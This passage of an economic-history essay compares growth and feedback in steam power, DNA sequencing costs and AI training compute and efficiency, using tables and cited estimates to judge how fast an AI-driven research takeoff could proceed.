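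Demand from outside the loop also mattered at the start. By 1700, before Newcomen's engine existed, British mines produced nearly three million tons of coal a year, largely to heat homes in London.

Crafts's figures for total steam power installed in Britain allow a rough check on whether the loop accelerated growth. Steam power rose from 5,000 horsepower in 1760 to 35,000 in 1800, 165,000 in 1830, 2.1 million in 1870 and 9.7 million in 1907. The doubling time was about 14 years in the first period, then 13, 11 and 17. Growth sped up a little and then slowed, so it stayed fairly close to exponential for a century and a half.

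Steam power also kept spreading when its cost stopped falling. Its annual cost in Lancashire mills was the same in 1830 as in 1800, yet installed power doubled slightly faster in those years than before. By helping to supply coal, engines may also have weakened the incentive to save fuel, since places with cheap coal had the least reason to buy efficient engines.

### How Cornish engineers shared their designs

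Cornwall had copper and tin mines but no coal, so its mine owners cared a great deal about saving fuel. Watt and his business partner, Matthew Boulton, set up 49 pumping engines there between 1777 and 1801. They charged each mine a third of the money it saved on coal compared with a Newcomen engine.

Nuvolari argues that Watt's patent held back progress. It was broad enough to cover any engine with a separate condenser, and Boulton and Watt refused to license it to local engineers. One of them, Jonathan Hornblower, had built a compound engine in 1781, which used the steam leaving one cylinder to drive a piston in a second. Ships did not use compound engines at sea until 1856.

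The mines' costs fell when the patent expired in 1800, but at first they neglected their engines. In 1811 a group of mine managers began publishing a monthly report, later known as *Lean's Engine Reporter*, on the design, operation and duty of each engine. Richard Trevithick built the first high-pressure Cornish engine at about the same time and did not patent it, so others could copy it. The average duty rose from 28 million in 1821 to more than 50 million in the early 1840s, through changes so small and numerous that a writer of the time could not say who had made them.

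Nuvolari gives several reasons why rivals shared what they knew. Engineers could not predict from theory how a new design would perform, so the results of other people's engines were their best guide. Investors usually owned shares in several mines and gained when all the engines improved. Mines hired engineers for one job at a time, so engineers benefited from a published record of good results. Cornish engineers took out only 14 of the 873 British patents for steam engines between 1750 and 1852.

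The timing supports Nuvolari's argument, since the end of the patent alone brought no improvement for a decade. However, the reports and high-pressure steam were introduced at almost the same time, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from sharing. Even with sharing, engineers still needed new machines to experiment on. Duty rose fastest while copper mining was expanding and mines were investing, and average duty declined slowly after the 1850s, when the industry shrank.

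### What it took to cross an ocean

A steamship has to carry its own coal, which takes up space that could hold cargo. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Break-Even Distance between Sail and Steam, 1850-1890* estimates that a steamer built in 1855 needed about 40 per cent of its cargo space for the coal it burned crossing the Atlantic.

Alfred Holt's *Agamemnon* of 1865 had an iron hull, a screw propeller and a compound engine. It burned about 20 tons of coal a day, could steam 8,500 miles without refuelling and carried 2,800 tons of cargo, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Agamemnon(1865); Passenger/cargo vessel*. At 10 knots it covered 240 nautical miles a day, so steaming 8,500 miles would take about 35 days and 700 tons of coal. If it could carry that much coal with a full cargo, it had room for about 3,500 tons in total.

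With an engine that burned twice as much coal, the same ship would have needed 1,400 tons of coal and had room for 2,100 tons of cargo. With one that burned four times as much, it would have needed 2,800 tons of coal and had room for 700 tons of cargo. Halving coal use from 2,800 tons to 1,400 therefore triples the cargo, and halving it again adds a third. On a 3,000-mile Atlantic crossing, the same two halvings would raise the cargo from 2,500 tons to 3,000 and then to 3,250. On long routes, better efficiency could decide whether a steamer was worth running.

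Larger ships helped too. Doubling a ship's length, width and depth makes its volume eight times as large but the surface that rubs against the water only four times as large. At moderate speeds, friction on that surface causes nearly all the resistance, so each ton of cargo needs about half as much coal. *Steamships, Part 2* (2023) explains that wooden hulls had almost reached their practical size limit by about 1840, and that cheaper iron allowed shipbuilders to build larger ones. The screw replaced paddle wheels, which worked less well as a ship burned its coal and rose in the water.

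Three Cunard liners show how these gains combined. Most of the figures below come from GG Archives' *Coal Used in Steamships* (1887). The *Bothnia*'s coal use per horsepower comes from GG Archives' *The Compound Engine and Twin-Screw Steamers* (1901), and its total coal for the crossing is calculated from its power and speed.

| | *Britannia*, 1840 | *Persia*, 1855 | *Bothnia*, 1874 |
|---|---|---|---|
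| Hull and propulsion | Wood, paddles | Iron, paddles | Iron, screw |
| Pounds of coal per horsepower-hour | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Horsepower | 710 | 3,600 | 2,780 |
| Speed in knots | 8.5 | 13.1 | 13 |
| Tons of coal to cross the Atlantic | 570 | 1,400 | 630 |
| Tons of cargo | 224 | 750 | 3,000 |

The *Bothnia* was slightly larger than the *Persia* and about as fast, but needed 1.3 times less power, probably because of its screw propeller and hull shape. It also burned 1.7 times less coal per unit of power. Together, these gains cut coal use per crossing by a factor of 2.2. The *Bothnia* also carried about four times as much cargo, but this comparison is approximate because its figure is in tons of volume.

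Steamers needed more than an iron hull and a screw propeller to succeed on the longest routes. The *Great Britain*, which had both, carried passengers to Australia from 1852 to 1875, but other steamers failed on that route because it was too long and offered too little freight. Compound engines saved little fuel at low pressure, so they needed stronger boilers. According to Crafts, the economic limit for a steam voyage was still about 3,500 miles in 1870, which makes Holt's ships exceptional. By the 1890s, better engines and light steel hulls allowed steamers from Britain to reach California and the Far East profitably.

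Chance, a common cause and feedback all contributed to the steamship's gains. *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023) credits part of Holt's success to the Suez Canal, which opened in 1869 and was not a result of better marine engines. Cheap steel was a common cause because it improved both boilers and hulls. The feedback came from steam engines, which had helped to make the iron and steel.

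Even so, according to Gresham College's *An Engine of Commerce?*, sailing ships still carried more than half of Britain's overseas trade until the mid-1870s. *From Sail to Steam* (Galofré-Vilà, Bogart and Álvarez-Palau, 2025) studied nearly 70,000 voyages to Barcelona and estimated that steam cut travel times by 61 to 70 per cent, but early steamers burned so much coal that they were profitable only on short routes.

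Progress in marine engines eventually slowed. Crafts gives coal use per horsepower-hour as 10 pounds in the early steamships (twice GG Archives' figure for the *Britannia*), 5 pounds in the early 1850s, 2.5 in 1870 and 1.25 in 1914. The halving to 2.5 pounds took less than 20 years, and the next took 44. Many people at engineering meetings in 1872 and 1881 wrongly thought marine engines were already close to their final form. Coal use fell by 13 per cent between the two meetings and by more than twice that percentage in the next five years.

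For customers, the combined effect was large but gradual. *Explaining Divergence in Ocean Freight Rates and Passenger Fares, 1863–1913* (Hatton, 2026) reports that freight rates fell by about half between the early 1870s and the early 1910s, while productivity in freight shipping rose by 1 to 1.5 per cent a year. Studies that divide this productivity growth among its causes attribute very little of it to lower coal consumption and much more to larger ships and loads. Hatton suggests that some of the engines' contribution is counted under those other causes, because better engines left more room for cargo.

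### Steam and British productivity

Crafts used growth accounting to estimate how much steam added to output per worker in Britain. The method adds the growth in steam equipment per worker, weighted by the equipment's share of national income, to the saving from making the equipment cheaper and better. Between 1870 and 1910, for instance, the annual cost of a horsepower fell by £3.90 in constant prices. Across 9.66 million horsepower, the saving was about £38 million, or 1.8 per cent of GDP. Spread over 40 years, this comes to roughly 0.05 per cent a year.

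The table shows steam's total contribution to growth in output per worker, in percentage points a year.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Steam made the average worker about 0.6 per cent more productive between 1800 and 1830, and added a further 8 per cent or more between 1850 and 1870. Its largest effect therefore came some 80 years after Watt's engine. In 1830 steam engines were still only about 1.5 per cent of Britain's capital stock and supplied no more power than waterwheels.

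These estimates leave out indirect benefits, such as industries becoming more productive because steam allowed them to cluster in cities. Crafts argues that such benefits were negligible before 1850 but may have been substantial afterwards. If so, including them would make the delay more striking. Growth accounting also does not show what would have happened without steam, since investors would have put their money into something else.

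### Would software have to wait as long?

Steam had strong complements and real feedback, but it still took most of a century to have a large effect. Someone who expects a fast takeoff can object that the causes of this delay were specific to steam. Each round of improvement required people to dig mines, build furnaces and cast cylinders, and owners had little reason to scrap a waterwheel that still worked. Engineers learned by trial and error, and until about 1850 they had no theory that explained why high pressure saved coal. In contrast, a better program can run on existing computers within hours, and AI systems could share what they learn far faster than engineers could through a monthly journal.

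The objection is strongest for a software intelligence explosion, which by definition needs no additional chips. It also identifies a difference between the steam and AI loops. Engines supplied the materials for better engines, but people had to work out how to improve them, and a thousand times as much steam power would not have helped engineers understand heat a thousand times sooner. If AI does the research, progress in AI speeds up the research too.

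But some of the delay came from slow adoption of known methods rather than from physical capital. Ironmasters could have copied Darby's use of coke decades earlier, and the makers of integer programming solvers were just as slow to use published theory, even though this required only programming. AI systems that read all the published research and tested it promptly might remove delays like these. They would find it harder to avoid trial and error. If the only reliable way to judge a new training method is to try it on a very large model, each test takes up scarce chips for weeks or months, much as a Cornish engineer had to build a full-sized engine to find out its duty.

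## The sudden fall in DNA sequencing costs after 2007

Transistor density and steam power grew at fairly steady rates for decades, but the cost of reading DNA suddenly began to fall much faster. It fell 13-fold in the six years to October 2007 and then about 920-fold in the next four years.

DNA carries genetic information in a chain of chemical units called bases, which come in four types, written A, C, G and T. Sequencing means finding their order. The human genome, a person's complete DNA, has about three billion bases. The Human Genome Project, an international public effort, published a draft sequence in 2001 and a finished one in 2004.

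### The cost per genome since 2001

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) tracked costs at the laboratories it funded. *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions* (Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand) lists the estimated cost of sequencing one human genome up to May 2022, when it was $525. The table gives each autumn's figure.

| Year | Cost | Year | Cost | Year | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
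| 2001 | $95.3 million | 2008 | $343,000 | 2015 | $1,245 |
| 2002 | $61.4 million | 2009 | $70,300 | 2016 | $1,356 |
| 2003 | $40.2 million | 2010 | $29,100 | 2017 | $1,844 |
| 2004 | $18.5 million | 2011 | $7,740 | 2018 | $1,392 |
| 2005 | $13.8 million | 2012 | $6,620 | 2019 | $695 |
| 2006 | $10.5 million | 2013 | $5,100 | 2020 | $512 |
| 2007 | $7.1 million | 2014 | $5,730 | 2021 | $552 |

These figures imply three very different rates of decline.

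| Period | Total fall | Average fall per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | 13-fold | 35% | 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | 920-fold | 82% | 5 months |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | 15-fold | 22% | 33 months |

Even within the fast period, progress slowed. The cost fell 21-fold in the first year, then 4.9-fold, 2.4-fold and 3.8-fold.

The fall in costs was probably less sudden than it looks in NHGRI's figures. The company 454 Life Sciences sold the first of a new kind of sequencing machine in 2005, but NHGRI left such machines out of its figures until January 2008.

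### From separate tubes to a shared surface

Until then the figures came from a method that Fred Sanger and Alan Coulson developed around 1976. In the automated form used for the Human Genome Project, it works as follows:

1. Laboratory staff break the DNA into fragments and insert each one into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply.
2. In a tube, an enzyme makes further copies from ordinary bases and a few modified ones. A modified base ends the copy and carries a dye whose colour identifies it. The tube ends up with copies of many different lengths, each with a coloured base at the end.
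3. An electric field pulls the copies through a thin capillary, shortest first. A laser detects each colour as it passes, and the order of the colours gives the order of the bases.

The result is a "read" of 500 to 600 bases. Each fragment needs its own reaction and its own capillary, and *Next Generation Sequencing* puts the capacity of these machines at 96 reads per run. One run therefore produces about 53,000 bases.

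The new machines put all the fragments on one surface. *Stepping stones in DNA sequencing* describes the version developed by Solexa, a small company that Illumina later bought:

1. Staff break up the DNA, attach a short known sequence to each fragment and use it to anchor the fragments to a flat surface.
2. An enzyme copies each fragment where it sits, which produces a cluster of identical copies.
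3. A liquid containing all four bases flows over the surface. Each base carries a coloured dye and a chemical block, so every growing copy gains exactly one base.
4. A camera photographs the surface. The colour of each cluster identifies the base it has just gained.
5. A chemical removes the dye and the block, and the cycle starts again.

After 35 cycles, the machine has read 35 bases from every cluster. With 100 million clusters, that is 3.5 billion bases, the output of 66,000 runs of a 96-capillary machine. Packing the clusters more densely adds little to the cost of a cycle, so it makes each base cheaper.

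### Why short reads need a reference genome

A 35-base read does not show which part of the genome it came from. If bases occurred at random, overlaps between reads would be enough to put the reads in order, because a sequence of 35 bases would almost never occur twice by chance. There are 4^16, or about 4.3 billion, possible sequences of just 16 bases, which is more than the number of positions in the genome.

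Genomes contain many long repeated stretches. If a stretch is longer than a read, reads from its different copies look alike, and software can't tell how to join them. A finished genome from another person solves much of this problem, because people's genomes are very similar. Software finds where each read fits best in this "reference" and notes any differences. *DNA sequencing at 40* (Shendure, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2017) notes that the first demonstrations in 2005 showed how useful even very short reads were once a reference existed.

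The look-up takes a lot of computation because each part of the genome must appear in many reads. People have two copies of most chromosomes, one from each parent. If six reads cover a position, there is a 3 per cent chance that they all come from the same copy and miss a difference on the other. With 30 reads, the chance is about one in 500 million. Extra reads also help distinguish real differences from errors.

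Reading three billion bases 30 times in pieces of 100 bases takes 900 million reads. A program that compared each read with every position in the genome would make 2.7 × 10^18 comparisons, which would take about 85 years at a billion a second. Programs such as Bowtie and BWA avoid this with an index borrowed from data compression. The number of steps needed to find an exact match depends on the length of the read and hardly at all on the length of the genome. Allowing for errors and real genetic differences takes longer, but is still practical on ordinary computers.

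Cheap short reads, a reference genome, and enough computing power to compare the two were therefore complements. By 2010, new algorithms had assembled a large genome from short reads without a reference, but Shendure and colleagues judge that genomes assembled this way were, on average, of quite poor quality.

### Which parts had waited for the others

Most of the parts were older than the fall in cost. The dates below come from the milestones listed by Shendure and colleagues.

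| Part | Date |
|---|---|
| Coloured dyes to identify bases | 1986–1987 |
| Sequencing by adding one base at a time | 1988 |
| Reading both ends of a fragment | 1990 |
| Software that scores the reliability of each base | 1998 |
| Copying fragments in separate colonies on a gel | 1999 |
| Human reference genome | 2001 (draft), 2004 (finished) |
| Copying fragments on beads | 2003 |
| Bases with four colours and a removable block | 2005 |
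| Bowtie and BWA | 2009 |

Computing power had been growing steadily throughout. *Cultivating DNA Sequencing Technology After the Human Genome Project* (Schloss, Gibbs and colleagues, 2020) describes the alternatives to Sanger's method in 2003 as older ideas that nobody had fully developed.

When a method needs several complements, most of them can improve for years without affecting its cost. When the last missing part arrives, all that earlier progress becomes useful at the same time. In the bicycle factory example, a delivery of brakes would turn a warehouse full of spare frames and wheels into bicycles. The jump can be large, but it happens only once, and growth then depends on how quickly the parts improve. Sequencing costs followed this pattern, with a 21-fold fall in the first year and much smaller falls later.

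It is harder to say which part came last. The better candidates are a way to copy millions of fragments without bacteria and a reference genome that made the results useful, because all the new machines shared both and reached the market within a few years of one another. Solexa's method could not work without the removable block, but 454 used a different chemistry, in which each added base triggers a flash of light, and a third group of machines used yet another. The removable block may explain why Solexa's version won.

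The timing was also partly due to funding and a cost target that several competing designs shared. Researchers were already discussing a $1,000 genome in 2001, and NHGRI later committed $220 million to more than 40 academic groups and 27 companies. One NHGRI call for proposals set the goal of cutting the cost of sequencing a genome, then between $10 million and $50 million, by a factor of at least 10,000. Shendure and colleagues credit the programme with directly or indirectly supporting nearly every successful commercial sequencing machine.

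### What a cheap genome leaves out

NHGRI calculates the cost of a genome as

3,000 megabases × coverage × cost per megabase,

where a megabase is a million bases and coverage is the average number of times the machine reads each base. For Sanger's method, NHGRI assumes sixfold coverage, so the cost in October 2007 was 3,000 × 6 × $397, or about $7.1 million. Illumina's reads of 75 to 150 bases need 30-fold coverage, so the cost in October 2011 was 3,000 × 30 × $0.086, or about $7,740. Raw data became about 4,600 times cheaper, but a genome became only 920 times cheaper because each one needed five times as much data.

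The two prices also cover different work. The later one assumes that a reference genome exists, and Wetterstrand and LoTempio write in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* that the $1,000 genome "is really the $1000 alignment". The Human Genome Project's draft cost about $300 million worldwide, and finishing it cost another $150 million. Later genomes depend on that work, but their prices don't include its cost.

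Accuracy did not suffer much. NHGRI's standard for Sanger data allowed errors in at most 1 per cent of bases, and by 2017 Illumina's reads were mostly more than 99.9 per cent accurate. The main loss was in read length. In some people, long stretches of DNA are missing, duplicated or moved. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand note that by 2004 researchers could detect such changes with Sanger's method, though at prohibitive cost, and that short reads made many of them harder to detect. This capability therefore got worse while efficiency improved enormously. Newer machines with much longer reads can find these changes, but Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand estimate that a high-quality genome produced this way costs about $20,000, nearly 40 times the figure for May 2022.

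In other areas, low cost made new uses possible. Prenatal tests count fragments of a fetus's DNA in the mother's blood to find extra or missing chromosomes. These tests need a great many reads, but the reads can be short. Researchers also count reads to measure how active each gene is. Shendure and colleagues think such counting probably did more to spread the new machines than whole-genome sequencing.

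NHGRI's figures include labour, chemicals, overheads and sequencing machines, whose cost is spread over three years. They exclude developing new technology, computers for analysis, and the work of finding and interpreting differences between genomes. These omissions mattered more as sequencing got cheaper. If analysis had always cost $1,000, it would have added almost nothing to the cost of a $7.1 million genome, but it would have made up about two-thirds of the total once sequencing cost $525. *The real cost of sequencing* reports that analysis was taking up a growing share of research costs. Shendure and colleagues add that the ability to read genomes had far outpaced the ability to interpret them, which partly explains why doctors were slow to use whole genomes.

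### Why the fast phase ended

Laboratories could move from 96 reads at a time to many millions only once. After that, engineers had to improve the new machines through denser surfaces, better chemistry and faster cameras. These gains could still be large. Between April and July 2015, the cost per genome fell from $4,211 to $1,363 when laboratories began using Illumina's HiSeq X Ten, after falling by less than a third in the previous three years. Wetterstrand and LoTempio explain that the system's chemistry was largely unchanged and that the gain came from running many machines in parallel.

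Competition weakened as well. At least six companies had competed during the fast phase, but by 2017 three of the rival machines were no longer in development and Illumina dominated the market. NHGRI recorded what laboratories spent, which depends on the supplier's prices, so if a dominant company kept some of its savings as profit, technical progress would look slower than it was. Competition weakened at about the same time as the easiest technical gains ran out, so the cost figures alone can't show which mattered more.

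By 2023 competition had returned. *Séquençage d’ADN, la fin d’un quasi-monopole ?* (2023) describes challenges from new and established companies and predicts a $100 genome soon. Front Line Genomics reports that Illumina claimed a cost of $200 per genome in 2024, though a company's own price is not directly comparable with NHGRI's figures.

### Did cheap sequencing produce better sequencers?

The clearest feedback came through the reference genome, which laboratories produced with Sanger's method. The machines that replaced Sanger's method were useful because this genome already existed. Experience with cheap data also exposed the weaknesses of short reads, which encouraged the development of machines that produce longer ones.

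The inventions mostly came from elsewhere. Schloss, in *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond*, traces nanopore sequencing to an idea from 1989. A DNA strand passes through a tiny hole, and changes in the electric current reveal its bases. The researchers got a grant from NHGRI in 1995 and in 1996 published evidence that the principle worked, but the first commercial machine appeared only in 2015. Another long-read machine, first sold in 2011, grew out of work by physicists and engineers at Cornell University who built extremely small devices. Of 67 researchers who won grants for new sequencing methods between 2004 and 2013, 35 had never received research funding from the US National Institutes of Health, NHGRI's parent body. Cheaper DNA data would not have removed most of the obstacles these groups faced, such as the difficulty of slowing a strand enough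 to measure it.

Using an experience curve to explain the fall in cost as a result of practice would be misleading here. The laboratories' cumulative output rose about 870-fold between October 2007 and October 2011, while their combined annual budget fell slightly, from about $120 million to $110 million. They could produce so much more mainly because each base had become cheaper.

The fall in cost is also close to a real case of Yudkowsky's test for feedback, which is to add suddenly to what a process has produced and see whether it speeds up. The cost of sequencing fell by a factor of roughly 920 in four years, but afterwards it took 33 months to halve, compared with 20 months before the fall. Other things changed too, including the level of competition, but a strong feedback loop should have produced some sign of faster progress within a decade.

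### How rare are breaks like this?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched the history of technology for sudden jumps. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in areas such as bridges, explosives and chess programs. It compares each new record with the level predicted by the earlier trend and expresses the difference in years. If a measure stood at 600, was rising by two a year and reached 800 five years later, it made 100 years of progress at the earlier rate in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

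AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, including 39 of at least 100 years. Many depended on uncertain data or on how the researchers drew the earlier trend. Only 14 were larger than 100 years and clearly departed from the trend. Ten events caused these 14 jumps, which occurred in 12 of the trends. Nuclear weapons, for example, represented about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per unit weight of explosive. The ratings of the best chess programs showed no jump of even ten years between 1984 and 2018.

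Twelve out of 38 is probably far above the normal rate, because AI Impacts chose trends it expected to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, an independent survey, found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guessed that about four would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, and thought even four might be too many.

AI Impacts did not include DNA sequencing in its case studies, but its method can be applied to the NHGRI figures. The largest quarterly fall of the fast phase was 2.3-fold, equal to about two years of progress at the earlier rate and well short of the ten-year threshold. If the whole period from October 2007 to October 2011 counts as one event, sequencing made 16 years of progress in four, a discontinuity of 12 years. By May 2022, slower progress had reduced the lead over the old trend to about eight years.

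A count of sudden jumps can therefore miss a period when progress is several times faster than before but spread over a few years. AI Impacts recorded some lasting changes of pace separately. For instance, the land speed record rose by 164 miles per hour a year after the first jet-powered cars, compared with 1.8 before.

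## AI since 2012

AI improved suddenly in 2012, and as with DNA sequencing, most of the components behind the jump already existed. In the yearly ImageNet contest, programs named the object in a photograph and were marked correct if the right label was among their five guesses. The lowest error rate was 28.2 per cent in 2010 and 25.8 per cent in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto reduced it to 15.3 per cent, an improvement more than four times as large as the previous year's.

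Their program was a neural network, which has millions of adjustable numbers (parameters) that a computer tunes on examples. The basic design dated from the 1980s, but ImageNet now offered 1.2 million labelled photographs to train on, and two graphics chips (GPUs) made for video games could do the training in less than a week. The team also used a simpler formula for the artificial neurons, which made a small test network learn six times as fast, and switched off random neurons during training to keep the network from merely memorising its examples.

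These parts came together largely by chance. Gamers had paid for GPU development, the photographs came from the internet, and neural network researchers had little influence on either. The parts were also complements, since a network with 60 million parameters needs many examples, and training on that many was impractical without GPUs. After 2012, companies began to pay for larger datasets and more chips, so the gains no longer depended on chance.

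### Computation, chips and money

Researchers estimate the computation in a training run in two ways, one of which starts from the hardware. The two GPUs of 2012 could each perform about 1.6 × 10^12 operations a second, so their maximum over five and a half days was about 1.5 × 10^18 operations. Programs rarely use more than a fraction of a chip's top speed, and if this one used a third, the total was about 5 × 10^17.

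The other method starts from the model. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of text. OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took

6 × 1.75 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11 ≈ 3 × 10^23 operations.

That is about 600,000 times the 2012 figure in under eight years, or more than fivefold a year. Epoch AI fitted a trend to many large models and estimated growth of four to five times a year between 2010 and 2024. Estimates for newer models are less reliable because companies have mostly stopped publishing these details.

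Most of the growth in training computation came from higher spending. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of the largest training runs, including electricity and a share of the chips' price, rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016, while computation per dollar improved by about 30 per cent a year. Multiplying these gives growth of about 3.1-fold a year, less than the measured four- to fivefold. Some of the difference may come from chips that calculate with less precise numbers, and some from errors in the estimates.

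The supply of chips limits this growth. As noted in the section on foom, the computing capacity sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the largest training runs grew 4.5-fold a year while supply grew 2.5-fold, their share of the world's chips would rise almost 20-fold in five years. Training runs can outgrow supply for a while when their share is small, but not indefinitely.

### The price and speed of running a model

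The price of running a model has fallen faster than any other measure here. In 2025 Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that could reach a given score on a test. It fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of doctoral-level science questions fell by a factor of about 40 a year.

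These prices are per token. Newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so the price of a completed task has fallen less. Prices also reflect competition and profit margins. Part of the remaining fall comes from smaller models that perform as well as earlier, larger ones.

Serial speed has improved much more slowly. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the parameters in use from memory. According to Nvidia's specifications, memory reading speed rose from about 2 terabytes a second on its A100 chip of 2020 to 8 on its B200 of 2024, or about 40 per cent a year. If a model has to read 50 gigabytes of parameters per token, a single chip working on one text at a time can therefore write at most 40 tokens a second at the A100's speed and 160 at the B200's. Over the same period, the number of operations a chip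 could perform per second rose about sevenfold, but this mainly helps it work on many texts at once. Developers can increase serial speed further by spreading a model over several chips or by using only some of its parameters for each token.

| Measure | Growth per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | 4–5-fold | Model size and data, or chips and time |
| Cost of the largest training runs | 2.4-fold | Prices of chips and electricity |
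| AI computing capacity sold | 2.5-fold | Estimated chip sales |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3-fold | Chip prices and specifications |
| Fall in price for a fixed test score | 9–900-fold | Cheapest model to reach the score |
| Memory speed per chip | 1.4-fold | Chip specifications |

These rates cover different periods, so some are not current. Multiplying them together would count some gains twice, because spending and chip prices contribute to the growth in training computation.

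### Why estimates of training efficiency disagree

Algorithmic efficiency in training is harder to measure. In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho collected the main estimates of how quickly the computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls. The table also includes a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, and Ho's best guess.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
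|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5–64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3-fold | 2–40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2–50 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20-fold | 2–200 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | 2.2-fold | not given |
| Ho, 2026 | 10-fold | 2–50 |

The differences matter because they compound. After three years, a threefold annual gain amounts to 27-fold and a tenfold gain to 1,000-fold.

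A shortage of data causes some of the disagreement. To measure efficiency, researchers need to know when a model was released, how capable it is and how much computation its training took, but they often have to guess the amount of computation. Benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) also become too easy within a few years, so few cover a long period.

The simplest method is to pick a level of ability and draw a line through the models that reached it with less and less computation. With only a handful of models, the line can be implausibly steep. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training computation. A fivefold gain every month would compound to about 240 million-fold (5^12) in a year, but part of the gap reflects a difference between the two companies.

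More elaborate methods fit an equation that relates ability to computation and time. Ho's 2024 study assumed that all companies had equally good software at any date. Ho now calls that assumption clearly false and cites Parker Whitfill's argument that software progress could be as much as nine times slower than Ho's model implied.

The studies also measure different things. Ho's 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The tenfold figure includes post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions, use tools and reason at length. Early reasoning models gained about another factor of ten on some science and mathematics tests. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of a 700-fold fall in the computation needed to match GPT-2 works out at about 2.5-fold a year, but it concerns text prediction at a low, fixed level of performance.

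Better data may account for much of what researchers call algorithmic progress. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the ability of a larger model, BERT, with 3 per cent of the training computation. The saving disappears if BERT's own training is counted. Distillation also doesn't raise the highest ability reached so far, since a large model had to reach it first.

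"Several-fold a year" is about as precise as the evidence allows. Ho's tenfold guess is plausible for recent progress that includes better data and post-training, but it shouldn't be read as the rate at which people invent better algorithms.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Ho doubts that algorithms alone could explain a tenfold annual gain. At that rate, the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would have brought a millionfold improvement, yet the two models have broadly similar designs. Likely explanations include better data and scale-dependence, meaning that new methods improve efficiency more in larger training runs.

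Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an LSTM, the older design it replaced. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 training operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the trend holds up to 10^23 operations, about the size of GPT-3's training run, the advantage grows to more than 20,000-fold. That averages 2.2-fold a year over the dozen years the study covers.

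Suppose a laboratory trains an LSTM with 10^15 operations. Switching to the Transformer at that scale would be equivalent to using 6.3 times as much computation. At 30 times the scale, or 3 × 10^16 operations, the Transformer's advantage is 26-fold, so an LSTM would need 30 × 26 = 780 times the original computation to match it. This is about four times the 189 obtained by multiplying the separate gains of 6.3 and 30, and the extra factor appears only when both the design and the amount of computation change. Similarly, the time leap experiment found that some solvers gained far more than others from a new computer.

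The advantage rose from 6.3 to 26 only because the amount of computation grew. Someone who measured efficiency over the same period might make the opposite mistake and conclude that researchers kept finding better algorithms. If computation stopped growing, this part of the progress would stop too. In the study, most of the gain came from two innovations, the Transformer and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from.

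Gundlach and colleagues ran small experiments, using no more than 10^18 operations, so the 20,000-fold figure relies on extrapolating a trend across five orders of magnitude. It also leaves out post-training. Scale-dependence cannot explain all of the efficiency gains. Ho notes that models improved in the year before the 2026 review without much growth in training computation, which points to better data. If so, efficiency kept rising even though growth in training computation, one of its supposed causes, had nearly stalled.

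### Adding up the orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based a forecast on such rates in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected computation and algorithms each to contribute about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly 3.2-fold, which multiply to a tenfold gain. For the four years after GPT-4's release in 2023, he estimated two to three orders of magnitude from computation and one to three from algorithms. His best guess for the total was about five orders of magnitude, a 100,000-fold increase in "effective compute", the computation that the old methods would need to match the new ones.

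Aschenbrenner separately counted "unhobbling", his term for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools or time to reason. Taking all of these together, he thought it strikingly plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

The forecast has been fairly accurate so far. Aschenbrenner expected the largest cluster of AI chips to draw about a gigawatt in 2026, and Colossus 2 had come close by September. Efficiency has probably grown at least as fast as he assumed. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Research acceleration*, also published in September, that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, slightly later than Aschenbrenner predicted.

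But a forecast can be accurate even if the sum behind it is flawed. Gains that depend on scale come partly from computation and partly from algorithms, so the total depends on the scale at which they were measured. Adding unhobbling to Ho's tenfold figure would count post-training twice. Distillation counts as a gain in effective compute, but it doesn't extend what the best models can do. Some of these errors raise the total and others lower it, so they may have partly cancelled out.

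### How long a task can AI complete?

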